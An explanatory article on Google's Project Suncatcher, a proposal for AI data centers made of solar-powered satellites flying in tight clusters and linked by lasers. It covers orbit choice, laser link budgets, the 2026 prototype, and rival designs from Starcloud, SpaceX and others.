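# Project Suncatcher: Google's plan for data centers made of laser-linked satellite clusters

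## What Project Suncatcher is

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project to put a data center for artificial intelligence (AI) in orbit. The company proposes to divide the data center among many solar-powered satellites, each carrying some of Google's own AI chips. The satellites would fly within a few hundred meters of each other and exchange data by laser so that they work as one computer. Google announced the project on 4 November 2025 in *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute*. Google uses "moonshot" to mean long-range research with no assured result, and it groups Suncatcher with its self-driving cars and quantum computers.

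Travis Beals, a senior director in a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence, leads the project. Planet, a company that photographs the Earth with its own satellites, builds the test satellites with Google and operates them. The first reached orbit on 1 October 2026 aboard a SpaceX rocket, Beals reported in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), the satellite is the size of a refrigerator and holds four AI chips.

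The rest of the system exists only as a design. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) worked out its main parts in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, and Beals (2025) summarized the design more plainly in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Below, a cluster means a group of satellites that fly within about a kilometer of a common center and work as one computer. The constellation means all the system's satellites, whether they form one cluster or hundreds.

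### Why Google wants computers in orbit

Google's case for Project Suncatcher starts with AI's growing demand for energy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, technologies whose use spread into nearly everything, and they expect demand for computing to keep growing in the same way. Google cut the energy used per Gemini query by a factor of 33 within a year, but data centers' energy demand still rose because AI use grew faster. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in May 2026 that demand for AI services exceeded supply. NPR reported that he expected the company to invest $180 billion to $190 billion that year, more than six times as much as in 2022.

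The argument for Suncatcher cites the Sun's output of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. Pichai made the same comparison in a television interview that Fortune reported. Solar farms on Earth draw on the same Sun, so the case for orbit depends more on how much energy each panel receives. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that a panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at mid-latitude on Earth.

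A short calculation shows where a factor of eight could come from. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1.361 kilowatts to each square meter that faces it. Over the 8,766 hours of a year without night or clouds, that makes about 11,900 kilowatt-hours. A square meter of level ground at mid-latitude typically receives about one eighth of that, or roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours. A sunny desert may receive 2,200, which reduces the advantage to between five and six times, so the qualifier "up to" matters.

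Isaac Asimov described collecting solar power in space in a 1941 short story, and engineers have proposed ways of doing it since the 1960s. Getting the power down to Earth has been a major obstacle for all these proposals. Suncatcher avoids the problem by putting the computers in orbit with the solar panels, so only data has to cross the atmosphere. A typed question and its answer amount to a few kilobytes. Google says computing in orbit would also save land and water on Earth.

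Project Suncatcher is not a remedy for the current shortage. Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in space to be cheaper than computing on the ground within five years. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they are working backward from a future in which most AI computation happens in space. Their nearer-term goal is to show that an orbiting system can perform roughly as well as a data center on the ground.

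### An orbit that keeps facing the Sun

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. At 650 kilometers, the altitude in Google's example, a satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometers per second and circles the Earth in roughly 98 minutes. Rockets reach this region more cheaply than higher orbits, and signals to and from the ground arrive sooner. But most low orbits are poorly suited to solar power, because a satellite at 650 kilometers can spend as much as 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow.

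A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids this problem by using the bulge at the Earth's equator. If the Earth were perfectly round, the plane of a satellite's orbit would keep the same direction among the stars all year. Because the Earth travels around the Sun, a plane that faced the Sun squarely in one month would be edge-on to it three months later. But the pull of the bulge slowly swivels the plane. If the orbit is tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, so that the satellite passes near both poles, the plane swivels by just under one degree a day. It makes one full turn a year, matching the Earth's motion around the Sun.

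A sun-synchronous orbit can be set at any fixed angle to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so the ground below it is always close to sunrise or sunset. Its panels get almost continuous sunlight, which means it needs much less battery capacity. The exception is a season of short eclipses each year, which happens because the Earth's axis is tilted.

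### Why the chips must exchange data

The chips on board are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google designed for machine learning and already uses in its data centers on Earth. An AI model turns an input into an output by multiplying lists of numbers by very large tables of numbers, called weights, in one layer after another. A TPU does many of these multiplications at once. Many other companies use Nvidia's graphics processors for this.

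The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread them over many chips. Each chip computes part of a layer's result. The next layer needs the whole result, so the chips have to pool their parts at every layer before continuing, for every word the model produces. Training, in which the model learns from examples, requires another exchange. Different chips usually work through different examples and compute their own corrections to the weights, which they must combine before the next round can begin. In both exchanges, a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle.

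Google's data centers therefore have a special network that joins TPUs directly, at hundreds of gigabits per second for each chip, and a second network that connects larger groups of them. Commercial satellite laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found, and all the chips on a satellite would have to share that capacity. They aim instead for about 10 terabits per second on each link, 100 times the speed of the fastest commercial link. That commercial link would need eight seconds to move 100 gigabytes of intermediate results, while Google's planned link would need less than a tenth of a second.

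A laser link works like an optical fiber without the glass. The sending satellite imprints data on a beam of infrared light and aims it through a small telescope. A telescope on the other satellite collects the light, and a detector turns it back into electrical signals. Without a fiber to confine it, the beam spreads as it travels. Over long distances, the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter of the light. High data rates need a lot of light, which is the main reason Google wants its satellites far closer together than those of any constellation now flying.

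### One request through the system

No such cluster exists yet, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not describe its software. The account below therefore assumes that the satellites would share work as computers in data centers on the ground usually do.

Solar panels power the chips and the lasers. When a person types a question, it travels over the internet to a ground station, which sends it up to a satellite. Radio is enough for this link in a pilot project, but a full-scale system would need lasers for this link too, and they would have to work despite turbulence in the air.

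The orbit complicates this step. A satellite at 650 kilometers stays above a given station's horizon for at most about 13 minutes at a time, so a service available at any hour needs many stations, or other satellites to relay its signals. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they acknowledge that the dawn-dusk orbit lengthens the delay to some places. Someone on the equator at noon is about 10,000 kilometers from the nearest point under the satellites' path, and an optical fiber over that distance adds about 50 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters for a chatbot.

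In the cluster, the satellite that receives the question passes it to the satellites that hold the model. Each computes its share and sends the partial results to its neighbors by laser, over and over, until the answer is complete. The distances add little delay, because light crosses 200 meters in less than a millionth of a second and the whole cluster in about seven millionths.

Nearly all the electricity the chips use ends up as heat. On the ground, air or water carries it off, but a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate it away. Google plans to use heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. They would move the heat from the chips to radiators, which would emit it into space as infrared light. When the chips finish a computation, the answer goes back to a satellite in contact with the ground, which sends it down to Earth.

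The test satellite has already done a reduced version of this. In late October 2026, Google sent it a prompt during a pass over a ground station, and Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, wrote a haiku on board. The satellite sent the poem down while over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. In *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), Beals called the haiku the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The satellite flies alone, so the test did not include sharing work by laser, the step that sets Suncatcher apart.

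### The reference cluster and what it leaves open

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated the motion of one example cluster to show that satellites could fly this close together. Most accounts of the project repeat the cluster's figures.

| Feature | Value in the design paper |
|---|---|
| Satellites | 81 |
| Arrangement | square grid, all in one orbital plane |
| Cluster radius | 1 km |
| Mean altitude | 650 km |
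| Distance between neighbors | varies between roughly 100 and 200 m during each orbit |
| Orbit | dawn-dusk, sun-synchronous |
| Data rate of a laser link | about 10 terabits per second |
| TPUs per satellite | open |
| Power and mass of a satellite | open |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not explain why the cluster has 81 satellites, but the number matches a square grid. A grid with points 200 meters apart has exactly 81 points within one kilometer of its center, and the cluster's radius is one kilometer.

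Google's researchers call the cluster in the table "illustrative", and it is not a specification of something Google has decided to build. They chose a square grid over a hexagonal one mostly because it is easier to describe, and they expect that new constraints could change the best layout.

The largest gap concerns the satellite itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say its size and number of TPUs will depend on "both economic and engineering considerations", but they do not work through them. NPR reported that Google now has dozens of TPUs per satellite in mind. If that means 24 to 60, a cluster of 81 satellites would hold about 2,000 to 5,000 chips.

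Power is just as uncertain. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used existing communications satellites as stand-ins when estimating launch costs. They estimate that the most suitable one, a recent model from SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation, generates about 28 kilowatts. A cluster of 81 such satellites would generate about 2.3 megawatts. Beals writes of later gigawatt-scale constellations, and one gigawatt would take nearly 36,000 of these satellites, or about 440 clusters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts, or thousands of gigawatts. They do not describe how one cluster would exchange data with the next.

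Google also has no finished design for cooling the chips, handling breakdowns, or providing the fast link to the ground, and leaves all of these to later research and test flights.

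## Why divide the data center among many satellites

Google has not settled the number of satellites or chips, but it has decided to build the data center from many separate spacecraft. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this approach "modular". The MediaPost headline *Google Tests AI Chips for 'Fractionalized' Space Data Centers* (2026) quotes the word "fractionalized" without attribution. In the discussion below, a fractionalized constellation divides its computing among many satellites instead of housing it in one large spacecraft.

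### Fractionated spacecraft and System F6

Spacecraft engineers have used a very similar word, "fractionated", since 2006. Owen Brown, then a program manager at the US military's research agency DARPA, and Paul Eremenko introduced it for a satellite made of separate modules that fly near each other and cooperate over wireless links. One module might carry the camera, another the main computer and a third the radio for communicating with the ground.

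In 1984, before the term existed, Pierre Molette and colleagues compared one large platform in geostationary orbit with a cluster of smaller satellites that would do the same job. They concluded that the cluster's benefits did not make up for its greater mass and cost, since every satellite needs its own power supply, thrusters and steering. Brown and Eremenko replied that this kind of comparison leaves out the value of flexibility. An operator could replace one broken module, add a newer computer years after the first launch, and spread the modules over several rockets so that one explosion would not destroy everything. They also pointed to computing on the ground, where networks of ordinary PCs were displacing supercomputers.

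DARPA set out to test the argument in 2007 with System F6, short for "Future, Fast, Flexible, Fractionated, Free-Flying Spacecraft United by Information Exchange". The agency wanted to fly a small cluster of satellites in low Earth orbit that would hold formation largely by themselves, share computers and radio links over a common network, and keep working when one of them failed. They would also have to scatter quickly when debris approached, then regather. Four companies studied designs, and in December 2009 DARPA chose Orbital Sciences to develop the system. A few months later it divided the work among separate contracts instead. It cancelled the program in May 2013, before any module had flown. According to press reports at the time, the reasons included the cost and the lack of a company responsible for fitting the parts together.

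The cancellation provides little evidence about whether satellites can fly and compute in a tight cluster, because DARPA had not yet tried it. But it is consistent with Molette's objection that coordinating many spacecraft costs money before it brings any benefit.

Unlike F6's modules, Suncatcher's satellites would all be alike, so a factory could make copies of one design, and one satellite could replace another, whereas a fractionated satellite that loses its only camera is useless. But Suncatcher's satellites would have to exchange intermediate results fast enough to keep AI chips busy, while F6's modules had to exchange little more than commands and sensor data.

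### Three other designs

The best-known plan for a single structure appears in *Why we should train AI in space*, a 2024 white paper from the American startup Starcloud, formerly Lumen Orbit. The paper describes a 5-gigawatt data center with solar panels and radiators covering a square about four kilometers on each side. Rockets would carry up computing modules, which would dock with the structure for power, cooling and data connections. Cables and optical fibers would carry the data that Google plans to send by laser. To address the objection that one big structure is fragile, Starcloud proposed to avoid single points of failure and let operators replace old modules without stopping the rest. The data center would start small and add modules as demand grew.

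Starcloud, the best-known advocate of a giant structure, now plans to operate many separate satellites. Rising (2026) reports in *Data Centers in Space* that the company has applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for a constellation of 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing between them, an average of about 230 kilowatts each. The application does not rule out a giant structure later.

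SpaceX also wants to divide the computing, on a still larger scale. It applied to the FCC in January 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that the filings covered as many as one million satellites. The FCC gave its approval in late November. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), the Starmind satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long and orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. SpaceX had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometers. *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the authorization as partial, with deployment deadlines that run to 2040. The license allows up to one million satellites, about a hundred times the number of Starlink satellites now in orbit, but does not require SpaceX to launch that many.

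In its application, SpaceX described satellites spread over many orbital shells, with lasers connecting them to each other and to Starlink, which would carry the traffic to the ground. Like Suncatcher, Starmind divides the data center among many satellites, but it does not depend on flying them a few hundred meters apart.

A fourth design puts everything on one very long satellite. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a square panel, about 1.7 meters on each side, that supplies its chips with one kilowatt. The chips sit between solar cells on the sunlit face and a radiator on the back, so neither electricity nor heat has far to travel. The satellite would have 16,000 of these panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2,200 meters long. It would deliver 16 megawatts, weigh 150 tons and fit, rolled up,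 into a single Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket.

Copper wiring would carry 800 gigabits per second over the half meter between neighboring panels. Google's target for a laser link is higher, about 10 terabits per second, but all the chips on a satellite would share that link. With 24 to 60 TPUs on board, each chip's share would be roughly 170 to 420 gigabits per second, compared with 800 for each one-kilowatt panel. Each group of 512 panels would run its own copy of a language model, and a full satellite would have room for 31 groups. Gaalema and colleagues assume custom versions of all the components, so these figures are targets for hardware that nobody has built.

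The table compares the four designs. Where their designers have not published an answer, the entry follows from the layout.

| | Google's tight clusters | Starcloud's single structure (2024) | SpaceX's Starmind | Long satellite of Gaalema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly in orbit | none | many dockings | none | none, but 2.2 km of panels must unroll |
| Structural mass | small frames; full spacecraft equipment on every satellite | very large frame; shared equipment | medium frames; full equipment on every satellite | radiators double as the frame; shared equipment |
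| Need for fast links | high: lasers of about 10 terabits per second | low between spacecraft; cables and fibers inside | low if each job fits on one satellite | low between spacecraft; copper between panels |
| Effect of one failure | about 1% of the cluster's computing lost; a dead satellite drifts among its neighbors | a dead module stays attached; a fault in shared equipment could stop everything | one satellite lost, far from most others | a dead panel affects its group; a steering fault could stop all 16 megawatts |
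| Growth in steps | one satellite at a time | one module at a time, plus more panels and radiators | one satellite at a time | 16 megawatts at a time |

### Google's case against one large structure

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call data centers "monolithic" when a single spacecraft would be much larger than any existing or planned rocket. They object that people or robots would have to assemble such a structure in orbit, that it would be harder to steer away from collisions, and that its structural requirements would add mass and complexity. They do not quantify these objections.

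The International Space Station, the largest structure ever built in orbit, shows how slow assembly there can be. It took 13 years and about 40 assembly flights. The station is 109 meters wide, and its solar panels supply roughly 100 kilowatts, one fifty-thousandth of what Starcloud's design calls for. Starcloud could argue that its identical modules would be easier to join than the station's one-of-a-kind modules, many of which were joined by hand. Identical modules could dock automatically, as cargo ships at the station already do, but nobody has joined kilometers of solar panels and radiators that way. The satellite proposed by Gaalema and colleagues would need no assembly because it would launch in one piece. The risk in their design is that the satellite must unroll into a strip about 20 times as long as the station is wide.

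Dividing the data center has a less clear advantage when it comes to collisions. The number of hits from fragments too small to track depends on the total exposed area, and a given amount of solar power needs about the same panel area on one structure as on 81 satellites. Dividing the panels therefore changes the damage from a hit more than the number of hits. The other satellites may keep working if one is lost, but if it breaks up, fragments moving at tens of meters per second would reach its neighbors within seconds. An article by a space scientist in Fortune (2025) described debris as a problem that Suncatcher will have to deal with.

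Radar tracks larger objects, so operators can dodge them. Dodging takes little fuel. By the standard equations of orbital motion, changing a spacecraft's speed by about one centimeter per second shifts it two kilometers along its orbit in about 19 hours, enough for an object headed for the middle of Starcloud's four-kilometer square to miss it. But a large, light structure bends and sways when pushed at one point, so it needs many thrusters acting together.

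A tight cluster also has to dodge tracked objects. Because predictions of their paths are uncertain, NASA reviews the risk to the space station whenever one is due to pass through a box around the station about 50 kilometers long and wide and 4 kilometers deep. A cluster two kilometers across fits inside such a box, so a warning for one satellite will often be a warning for all of them. A satellite that dodged alone could also drift into its neighbors' paths. In many cases, all 81 would have to move together, or scatter and regather as DARPA wanted F6 to do. Unlike the parts of a single large structure, Google's satellites would not pull on each other as they moved.

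As for added mass, a structure in orbit does not have to hold up its own weight, but it does have to withstand a slight stretching, because gravity pulls harder on its lower end than on its upper end. If the 150-ton satellite of Gaalema and colleagues hung vertically at their assumed altitude of 1,000 kilometers, the tension at its middle would be about 120 newtons, the weight of a 12-kilogram suitcase on Earth. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania propose using this force in a design that hangs computers along a tether tens of kilometers long.

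Making a large satellite stiff enough probably takes more mass than making it strong enough, since a long, flexible satellite has to keep facing the Sun while its thrusters fire. Still, Gaalema and colleagues estimate that their solar panels would yield about 500 watts per kilogram, against less than 100 for existing ones, partly because the radiator supports the solar cells without a separate frame. Even at half that figure, a single large satellite could be lighter for its power than a cluster of conventional ones. Google's objection applies better to Starcloud's structure, whose booms or trusses would have to span kilometers in two directions.

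### What dividing costs

Dividing the data center avoids assembly in orbit but introduces two other difficulties, fast laser links and close formation flight. It also requires more equipment, because each of the 81 satellites in Google's example needs its own thrusters, fuel, attitude sensors, control computer, power electronics and radio.

The number of telescopes grows fastest as satellites are added. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not say which satellites would link to each other. If each satellite linked only to its direct neighbors in the square grid, excluding diagonals, the cluster would need 140 links. Each link needs a telescope at both ends, so there would be 280 telescopes, each of which has to keep pointing at a moving target. Inside Starcloud's structure, 140 fiber cables would make the same connections.

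A cluster of separate satellites also takes up a lot of room. The 81 Starlink-like satellites would produce 2.3 megawatts, or less than one watt per square meter of the circle the cluster occupies, while Starcloud's square and the panels of Gaalema and colleagues both produce more than 300. Google's researchers note that if the minimum distance between satellites is fixed, their number grows only with the square of the cluster's radius. A cluster with four times as many satellites would therefore be twice as wide, and the outermost satellites would be harder to hold in place. Beyond some size, Google would have to start a new cluster and connect it to the first.

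In return, Google can mass-produce its satellites and start cheaply. It can launch one, learn from it, and change the next. Pichai said in November 2025 that the company would put small racks of machines on satellites, "test them out, and then start scaling from there", according to Quartz. Neither of the large designs can start quite as small. Starcloud could begin with one module, but it would have to prove its docking and its shared power and cooling before it could grow. Gaalema and colleagues could fly a short strip first, but that would not show whether 2.2 kilometers of panels unroll properly. Google does not expect to compete with data centers on the ground within five years, so learning in small steps may be worth more to it than the extra telescopes cost.

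### How large each satellite should be

Google's objections to a monolithic data center are all reasons to build smaller spacecraft, but not to fly them close together. SpaceX relies on the same advantages, mass production and growth one satellite at a time, without a tight formation. Google needs the formation only because it wants to spread a single job over several satellites.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an ordinary constellation cannot support the constant, synchronized exchanges on which large AI jobs depend. AI software on the ground assumes interchangeable chips and a fast network that is always on. Satellites in different orbits are in contact only for limited periods, and they differ in how much sunlight they get, how warm they are and when they can reach a ground station.

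Li and colleagues are writing about satellite networks in general, and Google's cluster avoids much of the problem they describe. Its satellites share one orbit around the Earth, so they enter sunlight and pass over ground stations almost together. Google chose this arrangement partly so that each satellite would keep the same neighbors. If the laser links stay connected, the chips would have something close to the permanent network that Li and colleagues find missing.

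SpaceX and Starcloud could argue that a big enough satellite does not need others flying close by. Nvidia sells a rack that links 72 of its processors into one computer, draws about 120 kilowatts, and can run very large AI models by itself. The 230 kilowatts per satellite that Starcloud's application implies would be enough to power one of these racks, with all its fast connections inside it, but the 28 kilowatts of the Starlink satellite that Google uses as a stand-in would not. For answering users' questions, Google's tight formation therefore matters most if its satellites stay small. Training a large model would still take far more chips than one satellite holds.

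Google may not keep the satellites small. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the company is considering a custom satellite roughly as long as a soccer field. That is longer than SpaceX's and too long for the example cluster. In a dawn-dusk orbit, panels that face the Sun lie in the plane of the orbit, which is also the plane of Google's grid, so satellites 100 meters long could touch if their centers came within about 100 meters of each other. To leave at least 200 meters clear between them, Google would have to stretch the grid about threefold, giving a cluster of 81 satellites a radius of three kilometers. It could instead use fewer satellites with more chips on each, which would keep more of the traffic on board and require fewer laser links.

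## How the laser links would carry data-center traffic

Even a cluster of a few large satellites would need laser links much faster than those now in orbit. Google's target of about 10 terabits per second is 100 times the speed of the fastest commercial link that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found. Beals gives a higher target in the shorter summary, "tens of terabits per second".

Newer products have narrowed the gap between commercial laser links and Google's target. Each of the three lasers on a Starlink V2 Mini, the model that SpaceX launched throughout 2025, carries up to 200 gigabits per second, according to New Space Economy. The next model, V3, has six links of 400 gigabits per second, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026). By that measure, Google's target is 25 times the speed of the fastest commercial link, down from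 100 times. All six V3 links together would carry about a quarter of what Google wants from one link. Much of the industry is further behind. The headline of SatNews' *Space-Based Optical Communications Scale to 10 Gbps* (2026) presents 10 gigabits per second as progress.

### How much light arrives

Engineers estimate the speed of a link with a link budget, which combines the transmitted power with all the gains and losses on the way to the receiver. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the Friis formula, which radio engineers have relied on since the 1940s:

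P_R = P_T × G_T × G_R × (λ / 4πd)² × L

P_R is the received power and P_T is the transmitted power, here 5 watts from a commercial optical amplifier. G_T and G_R are the gains of the sending and receiving telescopes. The sending telescope's gain is the factor by which it concentrates light, compared with a lamp that shines equally in all directions. A telescope with a 10-centimeter aperture, or opening, has a gain of about 32 billion. The wavelength λ is 1.55 micrometers, in the infrared, and d is the distance between the telescopes. L covers all other losses, which Google's researchers assume add up to half the light.

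The factors range from very large to very small, so engineers write them in decibels (dB), which turn multiplication into addition. Ten decibels is a factor of ten, and three decibels is a factor of about two. Power in dBm is measured relative to one milliwatt.

| Step | Over 5,000 km | Over 300 km |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitted power, 5 W | 37.0 dBm | 37.0 dBm |
| Gain of the sending telescope | +105.1 dB | +105.1 dB |
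| Gain of the receiving telescope | +105.1 dB | +105.1 dB |
| Spreading, (λ / 4πd)² | −272.2 dB | −247.7 dB |
| Other losses | −3.0 dB | −3.0 dB |
| Received power | −28.0 dBm, or 1.6 microwatts | −3.5 dBm, or 0.44 milliwatts |

Simple geometry gives a rough check on the first result. Over 5,000 kilometers, the beam spreads into a spot at least 190 meters wide, with an area 3.6 million times that of the receiving telescope. If the light were spread evenly, the telescope would catch about 1.4 microwatts of the 5 watts sent. The formula gives a slightly higher figure, even after the other losses, because the beam is brightest in the middle.

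Those 1.6 microwatts amount to about 12 trillion photons per second. The simplest way to send data is to switch the light on for a one and off for a zero. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a receiver needs about 71 photons per bit with this method, which would allow about 175 gigabits per second, close to the speed of today's Starlink lasers. A much faster link over the same distance needs a stronger laser, bigger telescopes or a code that uses fewer photons per bit.

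Google would fly the satellites closer together. Reducing the distance between them from 5,000 kilometers to 300, a factor of 17, raises the received power by a factor of 278.

### Many colors in one beam

More light makes a link faster only if the equipment can turn it into data. Google plans to use the kind of transceivers that data centers already buy for their optical fibers. These devices convert electrical signals to light and back. One transceiver carries 400 gigabits per second, as much as a Starlink V3 link.

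The transceiver reaches 400 gigabits per second by varying both the strength of the light wave and its phase, the position of its crests. The combinations give 16 distinguishable states, enough to encode four bits. The transceiver does this separately for the light's two polarizations, the directions in which the wave vibrates, so each symbol it sends carries eight bits. Fifty billion symbols per second carry the 400 gigabits, and the transceiver sends additional symbols for error correction. To read the phase, the receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, a technique called coherent detection.

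To go beyond 400 gigabits per second, Google would use wavelength multiplexing, which sends many data streams through one beam, each on its own color of light. A filter at the far end separates the colors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose 24 colors, spaced 100 gigahertz apart in frequency. At 400 gigabits per second each, they would carry a total of 9.6 terabits per second. A spacing of 75 gigahertz would fit 32 colors in the same band and raise the total to 12.8 terabits per second.

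Each transceiver needs about 10 microwatts of received light, so 24 of them need 0.24 milliwatts. Their dense code takes about 196 photons per bit, nearly three times as many as switching the light on and off, and at 9.6 terabits per second that also comes to 0.24 milliwatts. Over 5,000 kilometers, the receiver would get less than a hundredth of the power it needs. Over 300 kilometers, it would get 0.44 milliwatts, which is enough but less than twice the requirement. An aging amplifier and a slightly misaimed telescope could together use up that margin.

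The 9.6 terabits must be the capacity in each direction, since the power budget has all 24 colors arriving at one receiver. The design paper calls the figure "bidirectional", which is ambiguous because the paper also uses that word for the sum of both directions in a laboratory test. The 24 colors fill only half of the C-band, the range of infrared in which common fiber amplifiers work, so the other half is free for the return traffic.

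The same numbers can be used to judge TeraWave, Blue Origin's plan for terabit links over much longer distances. Blue Origin (2026) plans to start deploying the network of 5,408 satellites, with speeds of up to 6 terabits per second, in late 2027. According to SatNews (2026), the fastest traffic would go through 128 satellites at altitudes between 8,000 and 24,200 kilometers. In Google's code, a link with a 5-watt laser and 10-centimeter telescopes would deliver about 1/240 of the light needed for 6 terabits per second over 8,000 kilometers. If both telescopes grow, the received power rises with the fourth power of their diameter, so telescopes of about 40 centimeters would close the gap. Blue Origin could fit large telescopes to those 128 satellites, but telescope size matters far more for Google's example cluster, which would need 280 telescopes if each satellite linked to its direct neighbors.

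### Why the satellites have to be so close

A single 9.6-terabit beam works over 300 kilometers, so 10-terabit speeds don't explain why Google wants its satellites 100 to 200 meters apart. Google gives the distance as "hundreds of kilometers, or less" in its design paper but "kilometers or less" in Beals's summary. Both can be right, because the paper's figure applies to a single beam, while the tens of terabits Beals asks for require several.

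Moving closer does little for one beam once it has enough light. *Low-Latency MoE Inference in Space Data Centers* (2026), an independent study of language models divided among satellites, calculates the data rate with Shannon's formula, which sets the upper limit for any channel:

R = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

The data rate R depends on the width B of the frequency band in use and on the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio S/N. Because of the logarithm, doubling a signal that is already strong adds only about one bit per symbol in each polarization. More bits per symbol also require finer steps in the signal, which real transceivers soon fail to tell apart. Adding colors of light raises the data rate until the band is full, and after that the remaining option is to add beams.

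Spatial multiplexing means sending several beams side by side between the same two satellites. Each beam must stay narrow enough to hit its own receiver and miss the others. That is impossible over 300 kilometers with a 10-centimeter telescope, because the beam arrives more than ten meters wide.

At short distances, light behaves differently, and the Friis formula no longer applies. It would have a 5-watt laser deliver 40 watts over one kilometer. The formula assumes that the beam has spread far beyond the edges of the receiving telescope, which is not true so close to the sender, in what physicists call the near field. There the sender can focus the beam so that it narrows slightly up to the halfway point and then widens again, arriving as wide as it left. The greatest distance over which this works is

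L = πa² / λ

where L is now the distance and a is the radius of the beam at the telescopes. For a beam 10 centimeters wide, a is 0.05 meters, and L comes to about 5 kilometers. A beam half as wide reaches only a quarter as far, but four such beams fit into the same opening. The data rates in the table assume that every beam carries 24 colors.

| Beams in a 10 cm aperture | Width of each beam | Greatest distance | Total data rate each way |
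|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 5 km | 9.6 terabits per second |
| 4 (2 × 2) | 5 cm | 1.25 km | 38.4 terabits per second |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 2.5 cm | 0.32 km | 153.6 terabits per second |

The total data rate is inversely proportional to the distance, so the network depends on satellites flying close together. Satellites 200 meters apart could use all 16 beams, but at one kilometer they could use only four, and at five kilometers only one. Beals's "tens of terabits" therefore require distances of about a kilometer, unless the telescopes get bigger. A telescope with a 40-centimeter opening could hold 16 beams that each reach five kilometers, but it would be considerably heavier.

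These are best-case distances, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave out imperfect beams, telescope vibration and the light that each telescope's rim cuts off. If the nominal edge of a laser beam coincides with the rim, about 14% of the light falls outside. The opening would also have to be a 10-centimeter square, since four 5-centimeter circles do not fit into a 10-centimeter circle. But neighboring satellites at most 200 meters apart are well within the 320-meter limit for 16 beams, which leaves some room for such losses.

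Light that misses its own telescope can enter the one beside it and disturb the signal there, which engineers call crosstalk. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect coherent detection to suppress it, because the receiver responds mainly to light that matches its own laser. This works well against light of other colors, but if all 16 beams use the same 24 colors, a stray beam differs from the right one only slightly, in direction and shape. Google could give adjacent beams different colors, but each beam would then carry less data.

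### The bench test

In a laboratory test of part of this system, Google researchers used off-the-shelf components to send 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short open gap, for a total of 1.6 terabits per second. According to Beals, they needed only one pair of transceivers.

The test shows that equipment made for optical fiber also works when the light crosses a gap between two fibers. This matters because a coherent receiver usually takes its light from a fiber, so the telescope has to focus the beam onto a core about a hundredth of a millimeter wide. With 12 such transceiver pairs, each using a different color of light, a link would reach 9.6 terabits per second.

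Gaalema and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Google "confirms" the feasibility of links faster than one terabit per second at kilometer-scale separations. The test covered a short path, and the speed exceeded one terabit per second only if both directions are added together. Google has published calculations for a kilometer but no measurements at that distance.

The bench test also didn't reproduce the motion of satellites, which move around each other and shake from the spinning wheels that steer them. Nor did it reproduce the vacuum of space. Air bends light slightly, so a telescope focused in air can be out of focus in a vacuum, and a transceiver cooled by a fan on Earth needs another way to lose its heat. The test used neither 24 colors nor several beams side by side, so it didn't measure crosstalk. Google plans to test a link between two satellites in 2027.

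### Aiming the beams

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues allow the 10-centimeter beam to wander by a tenth of its radius, or 5 millimeters, over 5 kilometers. The telescope must therefore point to within about one microradian, the angle covered by one millimeter at a distance of one kilometer. They consider this "well within the demonstrated capability" of commercial terminals that work over thousands of kilometers.

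The pointing requirement is easier to meet over the short distances inside the cluster. Each of 16 narrow beams can drift by only 1.25 millimeters, but over 200 meters that allows a pointing error of about 6 microradians. A single 10-centimeter beam could be off by 25 microradians.

Google's telescopes can tolerate larger pointing errors than *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026), a paper on orbital data centers for communications networks, suggests. The paper warns that over hundreds to thousands of kilometers, errors of a few microradians make a beam miss completely. But over 5,000 kilometers, an error of one microradian moves the beam by 5 meters, and the spot has a radius of 95 meters, so it would take an error of almost 20 microradians to miss the receiver. The paper proposes using small, fast mirrors to correct the beam's direction about a thousand times a second, which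 is standard practice.

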